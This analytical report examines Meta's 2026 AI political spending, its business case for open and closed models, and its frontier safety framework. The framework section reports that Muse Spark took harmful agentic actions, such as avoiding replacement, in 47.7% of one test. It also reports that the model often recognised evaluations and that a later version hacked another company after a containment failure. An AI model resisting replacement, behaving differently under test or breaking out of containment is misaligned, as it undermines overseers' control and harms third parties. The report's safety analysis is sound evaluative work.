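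### Leading the Future and Public First

Two other networks spent large sums on the 2026 elections because of AI, and reporters often confuse them with Meta's. Common Dreams, for example, wrote that Meta's two smaller committees would work on congressional races in Illinois and Texas, but those committees worked on state races. The mistake is understandable because the other networks were spending on congressional primaries in the same states in the same month.

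| | Meta's committees | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Meta | The founders of Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others; Anthropic funds a linked nonprofit |
| Elections | State offices | Mainly Congress | Mainly Congress |
| Position | Against a patchwork of state rules | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards, with states free to regulate |
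| Republican arm | Forge the Future Project | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Making Our Tomorrow | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and announced it had $100 million. That figure seems to have included pledges, because the group had raised only a little over $50 million by the end of the year. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the offshoot planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation.

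Public First launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donates on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

The advertisements mostly avoided AI. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". It had spent about $747,000 on him by late February, and he won the nomination. According to The Texas Tribune, most advertisements from AI super PACs don't mention AI because polls show that most voters are skeptical of it. In Illinois congressional races, Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million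 supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

The most expensive race was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

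Both networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by October 30, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

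Stan puts the final total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. That total should exclude Meta's state spending. Most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the losers included Republicans it had supported. Democrats were winning across the country that night, so these defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money on either side.

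### What the win rates show

Leading the Future claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois after the first primaries, and Fox News reported that it next chose three House districts that Republicans reliably win. A group that backs likely winners can build an impressive record without changing any result. If it backs ten candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help, it should expect nine wins even if its advertisements have no effect.

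Meta's losses in Illinois do not show whether its spending helped or hurt its candidates. If each of the four candidates had an even chance and the money had no effect, Meta would still have won no more than one race about 31% of the time. The candidates may also have been behind when Meta chose them. A committee funded by two sports-betting companies also supported the three losers. It won seven of its ten races in the Chicago area and lost only the three in which it backed the same candidate as Meta. This could mean that Meta's support hurt those candidates, but three races are too few to tell.

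Measuring the money's effect would require comparing candidates who had similar chances beforehand, or polls taken before and after the advertising began. Open-seat primaries are the best races to study because many voters do not know the candidates. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising for Gober in one such primary. Its money is more likely to have affected that race than a November election for a safe seat, though the result alone cannot show that it did.

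Election spending can also influence politicians without changing who wins. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that lawmakers will probably listen to an industry that has spent heavily on elections, and may be afraid to anger it. That would help explain the small sums for Texas incumbents, who usually win their primaries anyway. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thinks the AI groups mainly try to elect people who already agree with them. Either way, the effect would show up in how legislators vote, which in Texas cannot happen before 2027.

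### Why Meta took back $25 million

A Meta spokesperson told the New York Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to say more. Meta set up and funded the committees, so it presumably asked for the refunds.

Many observers of AI companies' political spending in general point to the public backlash against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November, and Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers helped the Democrats.

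Candidates were also using the industry's support against their opponents. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. A Nebraska advertisement attacked Senator Pete Ricketts over tax breaks for Meta and Zuckerberg. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to campaign this way, so it has a reason to stress the trend, but campaigns usually test messages before paying to air them. In an Illinois press release carried by the Chicagoland Journal, Demi Palecek's campaign attacked her opponent, Braun, for having the support of a "MAGA billionaire", meaning Zuckerberg.

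The timing fits this explanation, since Meta had lost three of its four Illinois races by the time of the refunds. Leading the Future was cutting back too. Brockman canceled a planned $25 million gift to that network, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But these are decisions by other donors about other races, and nobody at Meta has said publicly that the backlash was the reason.

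Meta may also have committed more money than it could use. Most states had held their primaries by August, and many legislative seats are safe for one party in November, so a national committee had fewer races left where its money could affect the outcome.

Zuckerberg's growing influence in Washington is a less convincing explanation. He was in direct contact with Trump that August, and Meta gave $5 million toward the new White House ballroom. But Trump could not veto state bills, and his executive order had not stopped states from passing them.

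The refunds also suggest that Meta gave priority to California, where it had fought SB 1047. It took back only 15% of the Californian committee's money, compared with almost half of the national committee's.

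## Commercial reasons for open models and for the advocacy

Meta says it backs candidates who suit its business interests. The business case for giving models away is less obvious, because Meta spent heavily to train the Llama models and then let most people download them for free. Zuckerberg has explained his reasons to investors and developers, and those reasons also help explain which laws Meta fights.

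### How free models can pay

Meta took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 98% of it from ads on its apps, according to an earnings call transcript published by Meta (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic get their main income from selling access to their models, and they would put it at risk if they published their best ones. Meta had almost no such income to lose in 2024, and Zuckerberg wrote in his July letter that year that selling access to models was not its business.

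Free models can also raise the value of what Meta sells. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other and will pay more for it. A company can therefore gain by "commoditising" its product's complement, which means making it so widely available that nobody can charge much for it.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent on WhatsApp to answer customers, and each conversation is worth 10 cents to the shop. If the model costs 7 cents per conversation, the shop will pay Meta at most 3 cents to carry the conversation. If someone then releases an equally good open model, any cloud company can run it. Competition lowers the price to 2 cents, so the shop can pay Meta up to 8 cents. Over a billion conversations, the most Meta could charge rises from $30 million to $80 million, at the expense of the companies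 that sell models. Conversations worth only 5 cents, which the shop would previously have left unanswered, also become worth having.

The example resembles a real product, Meta's agents, which more than a million businesses were using every week by July 2026. Meta also buys AI from other companies. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that "third-party AI token costs" were one reason its expenses had grown. Cheaper models would directly reduce those costs.

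But Meta doesn't have to publish weights to get these benefits. Chinese open models also push prices down, and a cheap closed model can too. In July 2026 Meta undercut its rivals with a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg complained that their prices had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points out that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, as Google can.

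### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg gave investors other reasons on an earnings call on February 1, 2024 (Meta 2024). He said that outside developers make open software safer and cheaper to run. He also said that an open model may become an industry standard, which would make it easier for Meta to add other people's innovations to its products, and that openness helps Meta recruit researchers, who like to work on open systems.

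Even small savings on computing would be worth a lot to Meta. It expected at least $130 billion of capital spending in 2026, driven by servers, data centers and networks. If improvements made by outsiders let it spend 1% less than that, it would save $1.3 billion, about 50 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

Zuckerberg also explained why Meta lost little by releasing its models openly. He said other open models would be available anyway, and Meta's advantage came from its data and products, which it kept proprietary. He described this as a long-standing strategy of publishing general infrastructure and keeping the products built on it private.

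In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg added a defensive reason. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on phone software controlled by Apple and Google. He wrote that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build. In February 2022, Meta had told investors that Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users would reduce its sales that year by about $10 billion.

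Training its own model would protect Meta from that whether or not it published the weights. Publishing them also helps because, if other companies build on Llama, the industry's tools and specialized chips will suit Meta's model rather than a rival's. This benefit depends on wide adoption, so it is a poor reason to publish once developers prefer Chinese models, as many now do.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that skeptics thought Meta had come late to AI and hoped to disrupt the market by giving away a powerful model.

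Meta also makes some money from Llama by taking a percentage of the revenue of companies that host it for their customers, according to a court filing unsealed in March 2025 and reported in The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. The filing did not identify the companies, so it does not show whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all host Llama, are among them.

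The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in the same copyright case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), gives Meta's own forecasts. While giving its models away, Meta expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of at least $46 billion a year. The order does not divide these figures among hosting fees, advertising and other products. The 2025 forecast probably included some advertising, because non-advertising revenue from Meta's apps did not reach $1 billion a quarter until 2026.

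### How regulation changes the calculation

Testing and other duties before release cost open and closed developers similar amounts, but duties that continue after release cost an open developer more. Suppose criminals misuse a new model ten times a month until the developer finds a remedy after one month. A closed developer applies the remedy to every user at once, so there are ten incidents in the first year. An open developer can only publish a corrected version. If half of the misuse continues on old copies, there are 10 + (11 × 5) = 65 incidents. A law that made developers pay for each incident would cost the open developer six and a half times as much.

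The closed developer can also cover the expense by raising its prices, but the developer of a free model earns nothing from most people who download it. This gives Meta a strong commercial reason to oppose liability laws like SB 1047. That reason does not make such laws unfair, because the 65 incidents harm somebody whether or not the developer pays.

Rules that delay the leading developers can help a company that is behind. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, when Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in an essay published by Meta. If a rival is four months ahead of Meta and a review delays only the most capable models by a month, the rival's lead falls to three months. If the review applies to Meta too, the lead stays at four months, and both companies lose a month to any Chinese developer that isn't subject to review.

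Meta opposed delays for everyone, although a company that cared only about catching up might have supported strict rules for the leaders. Meta may have opposed delays because it expected to join the leaders soon. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that in October Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model".

Meta's position on distillation suits a company that is behind its competitors. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which would help Meta learn from stronger models and mainly hurt the companies that sell them. Meta now sells a frontier model, so it has more to lose from distillation than it did in the summer. If it still defends the practice when a competitor copies Muse Wonder, that will be good evidence that Zuckerberg believes in the principle.

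Meta also has a large financial stake in its request for looser rules on training data. The Kadrey order records that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. Meta then found that publishers often did not hold the rights, and it trained on books from pirate libraries. The judge ruled for Meta against the thirteen authors who had sued, but only because they had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases. Three months before the ruling, Meta had requested an executive order declaring such training fair use, which could have helped the company in later lawsuits. This request has little to do with open weights, since closed models need training data too.

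### Selling access to Muse

Meta changed its business model in 2026. On July 8 it opened Muse Spark to developers through a public API. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) presents the release as a response to demand. Three weeks later Li told investors that the API was an additional source of revenue and that Meta would soon offer it in more countries and to large companies.

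Zuckerberg described several other plans on the same call. Meta had launched a subscription, Meta One, and was considering renting out its computers. It would charge some businesses according to how much they used its agents, and might later charge only when an agent achieved a result, such as a sale. He expected a "significantly higher margin on selling intelligence" than on selling computing power. Users of the free version of Meta's personal agent will be able to buy more computing power at prices set by an auction. Veiga reports that by October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the agent.

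Meta needs new revenue to pay for its data centers. In the second quarter it spent $31.1 billion on capital investment, and its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was $784 million. In the last quarter of 2023, just before Zuckerberg explained to investors why openness was good for Meta's business, it spent $7.9 billion on capital investment and had free cash flow of $11.5 billion.

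The old argument for free models is weaker for a company that sells models. A business that can download Muse Spark Open and run it on rented machines has less reason to pay for Meta's API. Falling model prices still help Meta's apps and advertising, but they now also reduce what Meta can charge for Muse.

### What commerce and principle each predict

Meta's changes of direction make it possible to test the two explanations. The commercial explanation is that Meta publishes weights when it expects to gain more than it loses in sales. The principled explanation is that it publishes them because it believes wide access to models makes people freer and safer, even if this costs it money. Holding back a model it thought dangerous would still fit the principled explanation, because Zuckerberg has reserved the right to do so since April 2024.

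| Event | Commercial prediction | Principled prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta closes its best models, April and October 2026 | It closes them when it plans to charge for them | It keeps publishing its best model unless it finds a particular danger | It closed them and sold access; Wang cited security and performance |
| Partial reopening, August to October | It publishes small or older models and protects its sales | It publishes its best model on generous terms, perhaps after extra safety work | It published a small model freely and an older large one with limits on big companies |
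| Advocacy between the closing and the reopening | It concentrates on laws that also affect closed models | It keeps defending open weights, even with no new release to protect | It did both |

Meta's decision to close its best models fits the commercial explanation better. In October 2025 Zuckerberg still told investors that Meta's approach was "advancing open source AI" (Meta, 2025). Less than six months later Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. The two reasons he had given in 2024 for why openness did Meta little harm were still true, since there were plenty of other open models and Meta still had its own data and products. The main change was Meta's plan to charge for models. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Meta had begun to prioritize models it could keep proprietary and sell.

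The doubters' theory from 2024, that Meta published models only because it was behind, fits the evidence less well, because Meta closed its models before it had caught up. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth on a leading index of model intelligence and did worse than its rivals at coding.

The reopening is harder to interpret. When Muse Spark launched in April, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He therefore did not come up with the idea in August to please Washington. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, notes that Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised to open it. This would be expected if Meta were acting on principle. But by the time Meta published the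 weights in October, it was selling stronger models.

The licences fit the commercial explanation. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop, so it takes few sales from the API. The software developer Willison (2026) calls its licence "clean", an improvement on Llama's. Muse Spark Open could take more sales, and its licence has the revenue limit. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which suggests that it also took the dangers of publication seriously. But safety cannot explain the revenue limit, because earning more does not make a company more dangerous.

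Meta also had commercial reasons to return to open models. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and gain a political argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests Meta had noticed that the cost of running AI had surged and that companies wanted control over their models. Both are outsiders' interpretations, and one could find a commercial reason afterwards for almost any decision to publish.

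Meta's advocacy is the least helpful evidence for choosing between the explanations. Between April and August, Meta signed the Nvidia letter defending open weights, although it had published no new open model for more than a year. That is some evidence of principle, but Meta gave up very little by signing and protected its freedom to publish later. In the same months it was slow to accept federal testing of closed models, and it had earlier asked the EU to delay rules for open and closed models alike. A belief in the balance of power could also lead Meta to oppose government control of closed models, but that belief would then no longer explain why Meta should publish weights.

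Zuckerberg's stated principle changed along with Meta's business, from giving away model weights to offering personal agents that Meta can charge for. He may have changed his mind because he now thinks agents are more useful to people, but the change also suited Meta's commercial interests.

### Interest and principle together

Zuckerberg does not accept that he has to choose between the two. He told investors in July 2026 that putting technology in people's hands "has served both our community and our business well", and that building AI on the same values would make Meta a very strong business. This is a reasonable reply, because people can sincerely hold beliefs that benefit them, as newspaper editors can when they defend press freedom. But he was more candid about the business side with investors than with the public. The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power"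 in his August essay and none of "advertising".

Meta's closed rivals also have a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. Zuckerberg suggested in his 2024 letter that some of them lobby against open models because free models hurt their sales. In May 2023 OpenAI's Altman told the Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI was then the clear leader, and a new competitor would have found a licence harder to get. Anthropic, which supports audits and other rules for frontier models, sells only closed models and would lose less than Meta from duties that continue after a model's release.

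However, commercial interests alone do not predict what these companies do. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have burdened Meta's open models more than OpenAI's own models. Anthropic supported yearly audits that it will have to pay for, and Meta argued against a ban on the Chinese models that compete with Muse. Positions that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence of what its leaders believe than their essays are. Meta could most clearly take such a position by publishing Muse Wonder while customers are still paying for it.

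## Whether the advocacy fits Meta's own safety framework

Meta has also set out when it would refuse to publish a model at all, in its Frontier AI Framework of February 3, 2025 (Meta, 2025). It wrote the framework to carry out commitments that it and other developers signed in May 2024. Under those commitments, each developer should define the level of risk it would find intolerable, and should not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below that level. Meta signed them a month before it wrote to Wiener against SB 1047.

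### What the framework promises

The 2025 framework covers only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. A harm is new if nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Meta named six such outcomes:

- A model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help.
- A model finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them.
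- Automated scams cause widespread economic damage.
- Small groups with little or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- Skilled, well-funded groups obtain biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones.
- Skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new abilities.

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, or ways an attacker might cause it. In the scam scenario, for example, a model wins victims' trust, works across several platforms and moves the money, all for much less than criminals charge for these services. Meta then rates each model by how much it would help an attacker carry out the scenarios. It changed the rating levels in April 2026, when it replaced the document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

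| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help with a scenario. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |
| High | The model helps significantly but does not make a scenario possible. Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. |
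| Critical | A scenario would not happen without this model, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stop development. | Further development could itself substantially contribute, or a scenario would not happen without this model and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Develop only if the risk is acceptable. |

The 2025 test for the critical level was very hard to meet. If two developers each had a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen with the other one. The framework may also have covered few of Meta's models. According to its introduction, it applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its definition of frontier AI included only those that exceeded them. Llama 4, which came out two months later, did not exceed them.

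A leadership team approved each release, with advice from outside experts "where appropriate". Meta wrote that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to set numerical limits, so the ratings depended on expert judgment. It planned to keep publishing research papers and model cards (short documents describing a model), but did not promise to publish the ratings or the reasons for them.

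### What changed in April 2026

The revision replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level, which makes it look like a retreat. The change at the high level is small, because under the 2025 framework Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk to moderate and could presumably then release the model. At the critical level, the old framework limited access to a small number of experts and paused development while Meta investigated. The new one calls for heightened access controls and lets development continue once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

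Other changes made the framework stricter. A model now reaches the high level if it would be a material factor in a scenario. The first hacking outcome now covers networks with ordinary security, not only those that follow best practice. Meta added a third kind of risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. It also now defines a new harm as one that people could not cause without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer exclude a harm because a rival's model already makes it possible. SB 53 takes a similar approach. But when Meta measures a model's effect by experiment, the comparison group may still use existing AI models, which would make the tested model look less dangerous.

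The new framework also contains some numbers. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower for the two main hacking outcomes. This is a cautious limit. If all the exercises were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would reach it:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

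Meta provisionally rates a model as high risk if it exceeds the limit, until it has been tested on harder exercises. The model keeps that rating if, for example, it takes over a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm.

Wang, the chief AI officer, and a director of alignment and risk who works under him now make the decisions. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Employees will be able to report violations anonymously, but the reports go to Wang and the director as well as to Meta's internal governance staff. Meta also promised to publish a report on each frontier model with its test results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it.

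Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". This is mostly fair, since the framework covers more risks and gives the public much more information. But Meta still sets the limits, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed.

### How Meta applied it to the Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model was substantially better than human experts at solving problems in laboratory work, and Meta could not rule out that it would contribute to one of the framework's scenarios. Meta then added safeguards, lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model in its own products. In a test on biological weapons, the deployed system refused or safely answered 98% of requests. The framework gives 80%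 as an example of an acceptable score.

Another result was much closer to the limit. One test measures how often a model working as an agent takes harmful actions, for example to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score. Meta announced the new framework on the day it released the model, so it probably already knew the result when it published the 50% figure. Meta may have had good reasons for choosing 50%, but an outside auditor would want to see when and why it chose that number.

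Meta deserves credit for publishing such results. It also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, had found Muse Spark more likely to recognize that it was being evaluated than any other model Apollo had tested. A model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in use. Meta found that this recognition had affected Muse Spark's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities.

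The high rating matters more for open releases. Meta protected Muse Spark with trained refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' activity over time. Only the refusals come with a downloaded model, and fine-tuning can remove them. Meta did not test Muse Spark against hostile fine-tuning, because users of a closed model do not have the weights.

The framework requires more for an open release. Meta must consider attackers who can retrain the model, and must itself train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. OpenAI ran a very similar experiment with gpt-oss, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers base openness on demonstrated safety rather than on ideology or precedent.

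The small Muse Glimmer was an easy case because a copy of its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The much larger Muse Spark Open is a harder case because it comes from the same family as a model that was high risk without its safeguards. In October Meta said Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release under its framework, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that a full evaluation report would follow soon. The announcement mentions extra safety training but not what happened when testers tried to undo it, which is the most important result for an open model. Meta may have kept dangerous material out of the training data, since it said in April that it filters the data for its models. If so, the weights could be fairly safe even after fine-tuning.

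### Voluntary and enforceable duties

Meta has adopted most of the duties in the frontier laws in some form, but seldom in a form that anyone else can enforce.

| Duty | What Meta does or has promised voluntarily | Its position when a law or code would impose the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Has published one since 2025 and reviews it at least once a year | Called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it |
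| Testing before release | Tests for the risks in its framework, including hostile fine-tuning of open models | Objected to SB 1047's tests because no standards existed |
| Conditions on release | Will not release a frontier model until the risk is moderate or lower | Opposed SB 1047, which would have made a similar condition law |
| Outside audit | Accepted one in the White House accord | Refused the EU code, which calls for outside evaluators; no known position on Illinois's audits, which its trade associations opposed |
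| Incident reports | Reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | Accepted SB 53's 15-day deadline along with the rest of the law |
| Liability | None | Opposed it in SB 1047 |

Meta accepts legal duties most readily when it can write the standard itself, as SB 53 allows. It has most strongly resisted laws that would let a court or another outsider decide whether a model was safe enough.

### The charge of inconsistency

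This pattern is the basis for accusing Meta of inconsistency. Meta acknowledges in its framework that some models would be too dangerous to release. A company that has spent billions on its models has a strong reason to judge them safe, so somebody else should be able to check. But Meta has opposed laws that would require such a check, which suggests it wants to be the only judge of its models.

Meta's best defence is that people can agree about a danger and still think a particular law handles it badly. Meta can say that its framework measures what a model can do, while the laws use training compute, which Meta criticized as a poor measure in 2024. The objection to compute is now weaker, because Meta's own definition of frontier AI includes any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws.

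How well the defence works depends on the provision:

The final version of SB 1047 barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a catastrophe. Meta's 2026 framework requires safeguards to ensure that a model cannot "materially enable any of the catastrophic outcomes we have defined". These standards are very close, and the bill let the developer make the first judgment about the risk. Meta can fairly reply that Sherman's letter addressed an earlier, stricter draft. But Meta declined to discuss the August amendments, which brought the bill closer to what Meta now says it does voluntarily.

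**Standards for testing.** Sherman complained in 2024 that there were no benchmarks for the tests in the bill. Meta made the same point about its own tests in its framework eight months later, so it was at least consistent. Yet Meta considered its experts' judgment good enough to decide on releases, and a law requiring reasonable care and a record of that judgment would not have required much more. Meta has published its own numerical limits since April 2026, so it could not easily repeat Sherman's complaint.

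The defence is strongest on liability. Meta can test a model carefully and still think it unfair to pay for what a criminal later does with it, particularly when anyone can alter the weights. Its framework does not cover compensating victims, so opposing liability does not contradict it. However, SB 1047 would have penalized developers that broke the bill's safety rules, so it would not have made Meta pay whenever someone misused a model.

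**Audits in Illinois.** The auditors will check Meta against its own framework, so Meta cannot object that the law misjudges the risk. Meta has not publicly opposed these audits, so the charge of inconsistency applies to its trade associations but not, on the public evidence, to Meta.

Meta refused to sign any of the EU code five months after publishing a safety framework on much the same subject. If its main objections were to the chapters on copyright or transparency, it could have signed only the chapter on safety and security, as xAI did.

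If the Financial Times was right that Meta's lobbyists supported the ten-year moratorium, the defence fails, because the measure would have blocked good state laws as well as bad ones and put nothing in their place. Meta would have needed to argue that its voluntary framework was enough, or that Congress would soon act.

Federal testing is a less clear case. The April framework says that studying certain catastrophic risks will "necessarily include working with government officials", because they have knowledge that Meta lacks. Two months later, Meta was the last major American developer without an agreement on government testing. But the passage concerns workshops with experts, not tests of finished models, and Meta was still negotiating, so the delay looks more like reluctance than a contradiction of the framework.

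Zuckerberg's public arguments fit the framework less well than Meta's positions on some of these laws. In the August essay published by Meta, he proposed adjusting the strategy on biological weapons if harmful cases began to appear. But the framework covers only catastrophes that are immediate or irreparable, and it requires Meta to look for them before release. Meta's staff would break the company's own rules if they followed his advice and waited for evidence of harm.

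The charge is therefore fair against only part of the campaign. Meta had reasonable objections to the early drafts of SB 1047, and it can oppose liability without contradicting its own framework. It has no comparably good reason to oppose outside checks on whether it follows that framework.

### Outside grades and the August incident

Independent assessors rated Meta's safety practice poorly before the April revision. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade developers, gave Meta an F in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage AI risks, gave Meta 22% in July 2025, compared with 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 20% for Google DeepMind. These scores suggest that developers were generally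 weak and Meta was not unusually bad. All of these assessments predate the named decision-makers, numerical limits and reports that Meta added in 2026.

A more practical test came when Muse Spark 1.1 hacked another company, which Meta disclosed in August 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Aguirre counted at least three recent cases of AI models, including Meta's, hacking other companies. He asked what made Meta think it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

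The incident does not show that Meta gave its models the wrong rating for hacking. The framework's "high" level covers attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and nobody has reported either. But in April Meta had rated the original Muse Spark as moderate or lower partly because its hacking abilities were limited, and it had failed all ten scenarios in one test of realistic attacks. The next version was out three months later, and by early August Meta had to admit that this version had broken into a real company. Either the model had improved quickly, or some real companies are easier to break into than the tests suggest.

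The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Meta sets limits for models that evade monitoring or behave differently when tested, but it lists containment failures only as a subject for further research. Here the model escaped because somebody set up the test badly, not because it planned to. A better rating system would not have prevented the escape, but an outside audit of Meta's testing arrangements might have.

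Meta did disclose the break-in, and it says in its framework that it will promptly update a model's safety report after a major incident. But Meta decides which incidents are major, and the framework sets no deadline for telling the authorities.

### The promise of board approval

Zuckerberg made a further promise on August 10, within a week or so of that disclosure. Axios reports that Meta's "independent board" will be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. This would change the April framework, under which Wang and the director of alignment and risk confirm any new version and the board of directors only oversees compliance in general. If the directors had to approve the criteria, Wang could no longer relax them to get a model out on time.

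The promise restrains Zuckerberg much less, because he can replace directors who disagree with him. As Axios describes it, the board would approve the criteria but only review the releases, which is weaker than a veto. The timing of the review matters especially for open models, because Meta cannot recall the weights if the review comes after publication.

Meta can also change the promise, as it has changed the framework. Within 20 months, it had given the document three names and rewritten every level. The promise still has some value because Meta publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can see when it weakens a rule and ask why. A director who has formally approved a limit may also be embarrassed to approve a looser one a few weeks before a major release.

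State law could strengthen Zuckerberg's promise, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the law covers Meta and Meta writes board approval into its framework, California could penalize it for skipping that step. Meta could still remove the step, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. From 2028, Illinois's auditors could also check whether the directors had done the review. The promise would therefore be strongest under the kind of state law that Meta has tried to have Congress override.

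In its October announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta says that the model met the framework's thresholds but does not mention the board. Meta could easily show that the promise was serious by publishing the criteria the directors approved and their findings on each open model before releasing its weights.
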